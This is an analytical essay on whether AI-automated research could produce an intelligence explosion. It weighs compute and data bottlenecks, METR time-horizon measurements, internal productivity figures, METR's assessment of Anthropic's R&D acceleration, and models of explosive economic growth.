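Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the third case, in which even an unlimited supply of godlike AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Unlike a twofold limit, that would still allow an extraordinary acceleration, at least until diminishing returns slowed it.

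Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and they looked at how the companies responded. In their main model, compute per employee rose by 2.58 per cent for every 1 per cent that wages rose relative to the price of compute, which makes the two inputs good substitutes.

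Their second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. The largest AI models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, but the companies spent a shrinking share of their money on staff. This is what companies do when they can't replace experiments with labour, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two was about zero. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below one, progress can't keep accelerating unless each discovery makes the next one easier. They find that implausible because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

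Better algorithms wouldn't relieve a shortage of this second kind. They reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest models in the same proportion, so a company could still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

The data can't show which model is right. There were only 27 observations, one per company per year, and no figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second model, this in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they concede that the model's estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. The two figures may define research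 differently, but a gap that large is a good reason not to rely on either elasticity.

Other evidence makes the pessimistic model harder to dismiss. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to discover and test. Another group retrained older models with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli, the group could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except about 2.6-fold of it depended on training at large scale. If future improvements also depend on large-scale training, an automated workforce could invent excellent algorithms that a company didn't have enough chips to benefit from.

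A more hopeful explanation, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is that companies expected more compute every year and so had little reason to look for algorithms that would work well without that growth. If compute stopped growing, they might look for such algorithms and find some, though nobody knows how many exist.

Researchers can also use very small experiments to predict how some methods will perform at large scale, and Chan and colleagues think that more research could improve these predictions. Defenders of the explosion add that the ratio of compute to researchers has changed enormously over the years without either becoming a hard limit. That is a good argument against raw compute being a strict limit, but a weaker one if researchers need near-frontier experiments, since the supply of those has changed much less.

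Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending goes on compute. Even in the middle case, an elasticity of exactly one, a thousandfold increase in labour alone would raise research effort only tenfold if each input contributes in proportion to its cost. All the estimates of the returns should then be divided by three, which puts them between about 0.4 and 0.6. An explosion through better software alone therefore requires labour to replace compute much more easily than an elasticity of one allows. The need for compute seems a more serious obstacle than diminishing returns, because the best estimates of the returns are above one only if compute for experiments is left out.

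### Work that AI can't do

If people still have to do a tenth of the research, research can go at most ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. Once AI does its share a hundred times as fast as people, research already goes about nine times as fast, and improving the AI further would add little. A company could therefore have excellent automated programmers and still have to wait for the few people who decide what to build.

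The limit rises as AI takes over more of the remaining work. Progress can therefore keep accelerating without full automation, as long as the human share of the work shrinks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite a model of both software and hardware research in which automation that spreads fast enough produces an explosion even with some tasks left to humans.

Tadepalli estimated how fast the human share might be shrinking by assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length, as measured by METR's time horizon, and none beyond it. Tadepalli calculated from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. If the human share started at a tenth, it would fall to 4 per cent after one doubling and 1.6 per cent after two, raising the strict limit from 10 times to 25 and then to about 60.

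Extra work on other tasks can also partly make up for what is missing. With Tadepalli's value for this substitution, the ceiling when people do a tenth of the work would be about 370 times instead of 10, although reaching it would take an unlimited supply of AI labour. Slow efficiency progress set the tighter limit in 80 per cent of the simulation runs, so too little automation was the less common obstacle.

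This is encouraging for people who expect a singularity, but a task's length is a doubtful measure of its difficulty. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have answers that someone can check. A director may need only an afternoon to choose which of two research programmes deserves a year of the company's chips, but METR's tests don't show that an AI that can finish a month-long programming job will be able to make that choice. Chan and colleagues say that there is no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. If the last few per cent of the work consists of judgements like the director's, the human share might stop shrinking when it mattered most.

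Substitution makes other bottlenecks less restrictive. Thorstad argues that AI depends on many components, including search, computation and storage, and that any one of them could hold back the rest. A commenter on Harris's summary replied that a company short of data can use compute to produce more, or look for algorithms that need less. Substitution works as long as an alternative exists and doesn't take too many resources. This is a good reason to reject the idea that every weak component stops the whole process, but not to conclude that all of them can be worked around.

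### Data and training time

Data could be another limit. Companies trained earlier language models mostly on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies have addressed this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeeded. The same approach suits AI research, since an AI system can change some code and measure whether a model trains faster. It suits biology much less, because experiments there are slow and the results are noisy.

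Some researchers think that better data accounts for most of what is counted as algorithmic progress. If so, an explosion would depend on how well AI can produce data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering internet text gives a one-time gain, but that AI systems could keep building new practice problems and environments to train their successors. They also cite the opposing view that most algorithmic improvements help models learn more from the same data. Ho and Whitfill want companies to settle this with experiments that vary the algorithm and the data separately.

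Training a frontier model can take three months or more. As Ord showed, a fixed minimum time per round prevents growth to infinity but still allows very fast growth, so the practical issue is how short a round can get. Forethought notes in its report on automated AI research that algorithmic improvements have historically made both training runs and experiments more efficient. According to Whitfill and Wu, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve has already cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent.

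If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, a company can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but it can't do both in full. Companies could instead keep improving a model after its main training, which takes less time. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far either approach could go.

### Growth spurts

AI is likely to help most where it can easily check its own work, so an acceleration could be one of the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

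Suppose 90 per cent of the cost of running a model comes from a process that AI is good at improving, and the rest from one that it can't improve. If AI makes the first process ten times as cheap, the whole system becomes 5.3 times as efficient. A second tenfold improvement makes the system only 1.7 times as efficient as it was after the first, and a third adds 8 per cent. The AI's work is equally impressive each time, but by the third round it brings little further gain.

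Some processes also have limits on how far they can improve. Kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, can't use more than 100 per cent of the chip's capacity. If they now use half of it, their efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have a long way to go. AI's success with kernels therefore doesn't show how much it can improve the design of models.

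A stall could also be misleading. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, warns that experiments now or in the next year or two would test AI systems that can't yet do all of AI research. Such systems would soon exhaust the improvements they can make, and their returns would diminish. A later system that could do all of the research might not reach the same limit. Cunningham and colleagues also note that a narrow system could happen to find something much more widely useful, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples while people are using them.

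### Arguments from principle

Some philosophers have tried to settle the matter with more general arguments. In 2010 David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design almost nothing important.

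Thorstad makes two objections, which Harris summarises. First, the example shows at most that a small difference in ability can have large effects at one point on the scale, whereas Chalmers needs this to be true all the way up the scale. Second, the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design the first computer.

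The second objection seems right. The first is too demanding if the claim is only that AI could compress years of progress into months. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings of efficiency, so the returns would have to stay high only for that long. But Chalmers's principle has another weakness. If each system is, say, 10 per cent better than the last and takes as long to build, growth is merely exponential. For the growth rate to rise, the rounds have to become shorter or the proportional gains larger.

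Thorstad also criticises an argument in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that roughly constant human effort had doubled computing capacity every 18 months, so growing machine effort ought to do much better. Thorstad rightly objects that the human effort was far from constant, but the chip industry's returns were still about five after allowing for this. The bigger gap in Bostrom's argument is the step from hardware to intelligence.

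Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. How much this counts against an intelligence explosion depends on the units used to measure improvement. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. The feedback loop depends on how much useful research a system does, which none of these examples measured.

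One critic of Thorstad replied that standard models of economic growth already assume that ideas get harder to find, yet still predict accelerating growth if AI can do most kinds of work and an economy can turn its output into more AI workers. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad had presented diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as decisive, and that the burden of proof lay with those making the extraordinary claim. Both have a point, since the models show that diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion but aren't evidence that one will happen.

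Another commenter argued that humans must be close to the least intelligent creatures capable of designing something smarter than themselves, since our modest ability to do research is a by-product of simpler skills, such as using basic tools and understanding other people. This is a good reason to expect that intelligence can go well beyond the human level. But it doesn't show how much research each further step would take, which is mostly what people disagree about.

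The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that seemingly exponential growth always levels off eventually, because information processing depends on the number of particles within reach. Even a civilisation spreading in every direction could increase that number only as the cube of time, and any exponential eventually outgrows a cube. He is right, so known physics rules out infinite growth, but the limit is extremely remote. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, some 35 orders of magnitude more than an AI chip does now. Engineers will presumably never get near that figure, but even a limit a trillion trillion times lower would leave room for more than thirty doublings.

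Szabo's better objection, which gets less attention, was that machine learning works well only where a computer can simulate the thing being learned about, and most of the world is too complicated for that. His example was genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs by trial and error. After some twenty years it had produced about twenty useful inventions, mostly in electronics, where simulations are accurate. Attempts to make it evolve a better version of itself failed, because the only way to find out how well a new version worked was to run it. Modern AI has learned a great deal from text that nobody had to simulate, so Szabo was too pessimistic about machine learning in general. But AI companies still face the problem that kept genetic programming from improving itself, because they usually have to train a full-scale model with a new training method to find out how well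 the method works at that scale.

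## What measurements of AI research show so far

Most estimates of how quickly research yields better AI come from years when people did nearly all of the research. AI systems now do a good part of it, so researchers can measure how well they do it and whether the research is going faster. The most important result came in November 2026, when METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The public can't check the best evidence for that conclusion, and even if it is right, a doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself.

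### Time horizons

To find a model's time horizon, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a large set of tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses expert estimates for some tasks that lack good timings. It then runs the model on each task six times, fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

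METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several misreadings of a model's time horizon. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

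METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, or grown a little over threefold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. The same paper found that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

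Most of that change seems to date from 2024, which makes it weaker evidence that an intelligence explosion is getting under way. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the old tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days, also 3.6 months, for the period since 2024. The revised set gave 89 days. The November figure is therefore no shorter than either January estimate, and changing the tasks alone can change the estimate by almost a fifth.

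The research institute Epoch AI found a similar jump in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. In April 2024, the best score began to rise almost twice as fast as before. Around then, companies turned to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. This new training method, devised by people, is a more likely cause than AI speeding up its own development, because the models of early 2024 could do very little research.

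METR also found that, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But Moravec's equations showed that an observer would see a long exponential trend whether or not an explosion was coming.

### Objections to the measure

Estimates for the best models are very uncertain because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at a 50 per cent success rate, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours that METR thought was probably noise. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the new tasks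 in the November update are partly a response to that problem.

A more serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. METR designs them to be self-contained and easy to check, so that they are fair to models and to people new to the project. Real jobs are full of unclear goals, past decisions and colleagues who have to agree. METR acknowledges this, and found that models did worse on messier tasks. In its *Notes*, METR also reports that about half of the code recent AI agents wrote to pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, was not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

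There is reason to expect this gap, because companies train models with reinforcement learning, which works best on problems whose answers are quick to check. In November METR added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but designing a good test is an ordinary part of AI research, and one might expect a model with a 27-hour time horizon to manage it at least occasionally.

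A deeper problem with time horizons and capability indexes is that no scale of AI capability has equal steps. Going from one hour to two and going from 16 hours to 32 both count as one doubling, but nobody can show that they are the same amount of improvement. The statistical model behind an index determines how far apart two scores are, much as the designers of an IQ test decide how many points a given performance earns. Such scales can rank models, but they can't show that one improvement was twice as large as another. Any claim that progress is accelerating compares the sizes of improvements, and the same models might show steady progress on an equally defensible scale.

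Both scales show a speed-up in 2024, but their agreement adds little evidence for it because they rely on similar tests and could be distorted in the same way. It is safer to use quantities whose units are meaningful on their own, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance or the hours of work that AI saves a researcher. The hours saved are also hard to measure, however.

### AI at work inside the companies

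OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how well AI does real research tasks. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the software that serves models to users. OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

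Fitting a curve like METR's to those two pairs of figures gives a 50 per cent time horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. This is very rough, with only two points for each month, but it implies a doubling time of about five months. The October horizon is roughly a tenth of the 27 hours METR measured. The two are not quite comparable, because METR's hours are those of outsiders new to the project, and an insider would need less time for the same task, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain by that alone.

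In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam makes a similar comparison central to his case against imminent superintelligence. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's chart, and that the gap is widening. At 80 per cent success, he writes, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. He doesn't blame the charts' makers, who had no real-world data at the time, and he is right that forecasters should now prefer such data. But doubling the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months is still fast progress, and these are tasks in AI research itself.

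Anthropic's figures are more dramatic and harder to interpret. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of the company's merged code, and in the second quarter of that year the average engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another internal test, each new model has to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. As with the kernels discussed earlier, success at such a well-defined job may not carry over to designing models.

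Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argued that the increase implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done. For example, if coding is one of three equally important kinds of work, with an elasticity of substitution of one between them, eight times as much coding doubles total output (the cube root of eight is two). Kwa's argument assumes that the extra code is as good and as concise as the old code. This is the assumption most open to doubt, because when code takes almost no effort to write, people will write a lot that they would previously have decided wasn't worth the trouble. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

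OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. By October the median researcher was using agents at a rate that would cost an outside customer $2,400 a day. These findings suggest that researchers find the tools very valuable, but not that the tools could replace most of the team.

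### What people feel and what experiments find

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial that Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran in early 2025, reported in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. AI actually increased the time by 19 per cent. Outside experts had also wrongly predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

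This trial is out of date as a measurement of AI, though sceptics still cite it as evidence that AI doesn't help programmers. The participants mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. They were also experts working in code they had known for five years on average, so they had less to gain from help than almost anyone. The finding about self-deception is more likely to still hold, because it concerns people.

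A second trial had trouble measuring AI's effect because AI had become so useful. METR (2026) brought back ten of the original developers and recruited 47 more from August 2025, at $50 an hour. Such a trial requires people to do some tasks without AI. If those who benefit most from AI refuse to take part, or hold back the tasks they least want to do without it, the trial will miss the cases where AI helps most. METR concluded that this had probably made its estimate too low, by an unknown amount, and began to redesign the study. In a pilot it listed that November, everyone used AI and was randomly assigned either the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They all had eight hours to speed up the same piece of training code. This design doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it measures the improvement from one model to the next rather than the total benefit of AI.

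Many of the figures are self-reports. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR warned that people have difficulty answering such questions accurately. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and the questions were crude.

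By October, some Anthropic employees were reporting that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* traces the figure to interviews and informal Slack polls, and says it was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already considered what a smaller figure would mean if taken literally. If AI made staff four times as productive, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all its AI tools in exchange for every employee working four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay considered that very unlikely. Taken just as literally, a twelvefold gain would be like having each person do twelve weeks' work every week.

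The polls may still contain some information. A researcher who makes twelve charts in the time one used to take can honestly report a twelvefold gain, even if the project needed only one chart. The rise in reported gains from one model to the next could also be real, even if both numbers are far too high, as long as people exaggerate by about the same factor each time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

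Because of these problems, the company's results are better evidence than its employees' impressions. If AI is speeding up research, the models should be improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first attempt by outsiders to test this with extensive inside data. A small team worked with the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, and records of how much people used AI. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

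METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

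METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had recently published because it included newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have argued that there had been a single jump when Mythos was introduced, and no lasting change of pace.

The estimate of 1.9 also depends on choices in the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it treated the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' are. The first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high. As with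 every capability scale, a year's worth of points near the top of the index may also not equal a year's worth lower down.

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but stressed the uncertainty and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise, AI's help raised the pace to about 1.7. That is far below 12, and METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence. Employees told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, although METR saw signs that independent work would soon matter more.

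The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would speed up competitors too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one sceptic thought the assessment was "missing too much", and that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

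There are a few reasons to trust it anyway. METR accepts no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. According to Mowshowitz, its own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Evidence that changes people's minds deserves more weight than a conclusion they already held. METR was also willing to embarrass Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found a less reassuring account in the private version of the same document, where Anthropic said it was plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from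 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold the company had set for itself.

Any bias in the result is more likely to come from what METR could measure than from exaggeration by Anthropic. Most of the index consists of tasks with answers that are easy to check. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at those tasks without improving twice as fast at the judgement that research also requires. Anthropic did have a motive to exaggerate, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and a reputation for rapid progress would help. But it described the speed-up more modestly in public than in private, which a company trying to exaggerate would be unlikely to do.

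### Is the feedback strong enough?

A doubled pace doesn't show that AI progress could keep accelerating by itself. In a calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself if one more unit of capability raises research productivity by 15 per cent, enough to offset the added difficulty of the next unit. They estimated that the actual gain was 9 per cent and rising.

On that estimate, the loop was about 60 per cent as strong as it needed to be, so if a company stopped adding staff and compute, its progress would slow, though less than without AI. Naam put his own figures into the same model and found the loop five to ten times too weak. If the threshold stays at 15 per cent, that means a gain of 1.5 to 3 per cent per unit. The table shows how much capability would have to increase for research productivity to double in each case.

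| | Gain in research productivity per unit of capability | Units needed to double productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 15% | 5 |
| Cunningham and colleagues' estimate | 9% | 8 |
| Naam, five times too weak | 3% | 23 |
| Naam, ten times too weak | 1.5% | 47 |

The equations are the same, so the disagreement must come from the inputs, which are very uncertain. For Anthropic, the estimated gain in research productivity is twelvefold based on the Slack polls, but about 1.7-fold based on AI's effect on the pace of progress. For the same increase in capability, the first figure makes the loop look nearly five times as strong as the second. Naam gives more weight to how AI performs in real work than to benchmarks, which leads to the weaker result. The result also depends on the period measured. If the gain per unit is rising, as Cunningham and colleagues think,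 an average over several years will be lower than the latest value, which is the one that matters for what happens next.

Both calibrations came before METR's assessment, which bears on them only indirectly. Anthropic's compute was still growing during the year in question, but no faster than before. If growth in staff and compute had been just enough to offset the rising difficulty of research and keep progress steady, any additional help from AI would have made progress accelerate, even if the feedback was far too weak to sustain itself. METR's result is therefore compatible with either a strong feedback loop or a fairly weak one.

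This evidence is harder to reconcile with the view that AI helps individual programmers but doesn't change the pace of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks it also rules out the strictest views about compute, on which extra research labour is almost useless without more chips. He is right about that extreme case, but a less strict compute limit could still apply. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, and a speed-up of 1.7 is just below that ceiling. Davidson thinks it quite possible that compute shortages will start to matter later.

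METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. This would be the most important finding in the assessment if outsiders could examine it, because it directly addresses the main obstacles to an explosion. But Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, and METR says it isn't confident in the conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

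Davidson divides the loop into three links. Better AI must provide more research labour, that labour must increase total research effort, and that effort must produce better AI. He thinks the evidence for the first link has become much stronger and the evidence for the second only a little stronger. The third gained some support because part of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning working better than expected. He now expects AI to take over AI research considerably sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

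METR's finding doesn't undermine Naam's argument that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and METR's own tests of judgement support it. His estimate of the loop's strength is in more doubt. If AI accounts for most of the doubling in pace, research productivity must have risen at least as much as the pace did, and probably more, because researchers duplicate one another's work and ideas get harder to find. Whether that refutes his estimate depends on how much more capable Anthropic's models became over the same period. If capability rose by about eight units while AI doubled research productivity, the result would fit Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, but if it rose by 23 units or more, Naam's would be closer to the truth.

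## How far faster AI progress would change the wider world

Even if AI came to drive its own progress, life outside the AI companies might change much more slowly. METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, mostly on tasks with answers that are easy to check, but most work in the economy is harder to check. To change the world as much as a singularity implies, AI would have to become good at a much wider range of work. Firms would then have to use it, and people or machines would have to build factories, run experiments and treat patients.

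### Narrow and broad capabilities

Only the capabilities that help to improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, contribute to the feedback loop. A company's algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while AI's broad capabilities, which make it useful to hospitals and builders, grew no more quickly than they do now.

How much of the acceleration reaches the economy depends on whether each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds as much to broad capabilities as the last. Suppose efficiency doubles twice a year and each doubling makes AI 10 per cent more useful in practical work. AI's usefulness then grows by 21 per cent a year. Now suppose efficiency doubles six times a year, but each doubling adds only 3 per cent because there is too little data on practical jobs to learn from. Usefulness then grows by 19 per cent a year, even though algorithms are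 improving three times as fast.

Nobody has measured this relationship, and Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. An acceleration in narrow capabilities would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and most programming. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues suggested that AI might then solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

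### The case for explosive growth

An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years. At 30 per cent a year, it doubles in a little over two and a half years and grows as much in ten years as it would in about 130 years at 2 per cent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that growth could reach 30 per cent or more by the end of this decade, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

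Growth has sped up before. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied population and output over about a million years and found, in Ord's summary, that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. More people have more ideas, and the better technology that results can feed more people. If the growth rate is proportional to population, then population follows the simple growth equation with an exponent of 2 and reaches infinity at a finite date. That didn't happen, because people began to have fewer children as they became richer. Figures for most of those million years are also rough reconstructions, so the close fit shouldn't be given too much weight. But the record does show that growth was far slower for most of history, so 2 per cent is not a natural rate.

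AI could restart Kremer's loop, because an economy can turn its output into more AI workers much faster than families raise children. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled this in 2017 by treating AI as automation of the tasks involved in making goods and finding ideas. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) summarises the 2017 finding that growth could explode if AI took over both kinds of task completely, but that any remaining bottlenecks might prevent it.

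Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the economic models and found that fully automating production, so that machines could make more machines, would by itself dramatically raise growth. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. This complicates the usual account of the singularity, which starts with automating research.

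A rough calculation shows how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Jones and Tonetti assume that each dollar of capital yields about 40 cents of output a year, that people reinvest a fifth of output, and that 5 per cent of capital wears out annually. At those rates, a fully automated economy would grow by only 3 per cent a year. If the machines' owners reinvested half of the output, it would grow by 15 per cent, just above the 14 per cent set earlier as a mark of singularity-grade change. To reach 30 per cent with half reinvested, each dollar of capital would have to yield 70 cents, so a machine would have to produce output worth its own cost in about 17 months instead of two and a half years. The 40-cent yield is also too high for machines working alone, because today's equipment has human workers to run it. But machines designed by capable AI would presumably keep getting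 better.

### The slowest essential steps

Many economists accept that AI could eventually accelerate growth but expect this to happen slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that US growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. The gain is limited because a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, for example, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

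Jones calls such steps "weak links". The idea owes a lot to a second influential theory that Kremer published in 1993. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the Challenger disaster partly inspired the theory. The space shuttle exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold, which shows how the failure of one cheap part can ruin everything else, however good the rest is.

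Jones and Tonetti put numbers on this. Suppose AI does a share s of the economy's work in unlimited quantities and at no cost. If σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks, output rises to

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

times its old level. They set σ at 0.3, which means that tasks are poor substitutes. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 1 per cent. Cognitive work that someone could do remotely makes up perhaps a third, and unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by about 19 per cent.

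These figures are too low if people can change jobs. The formula holds the amount of all other work fixed, as if everyone whose work AI takes over stopped working. The last column of the table gives the figures if those people, and the equipment they used, move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there.

| Share of the economy AI does at no cost | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they all move to other work |
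|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.78 times |
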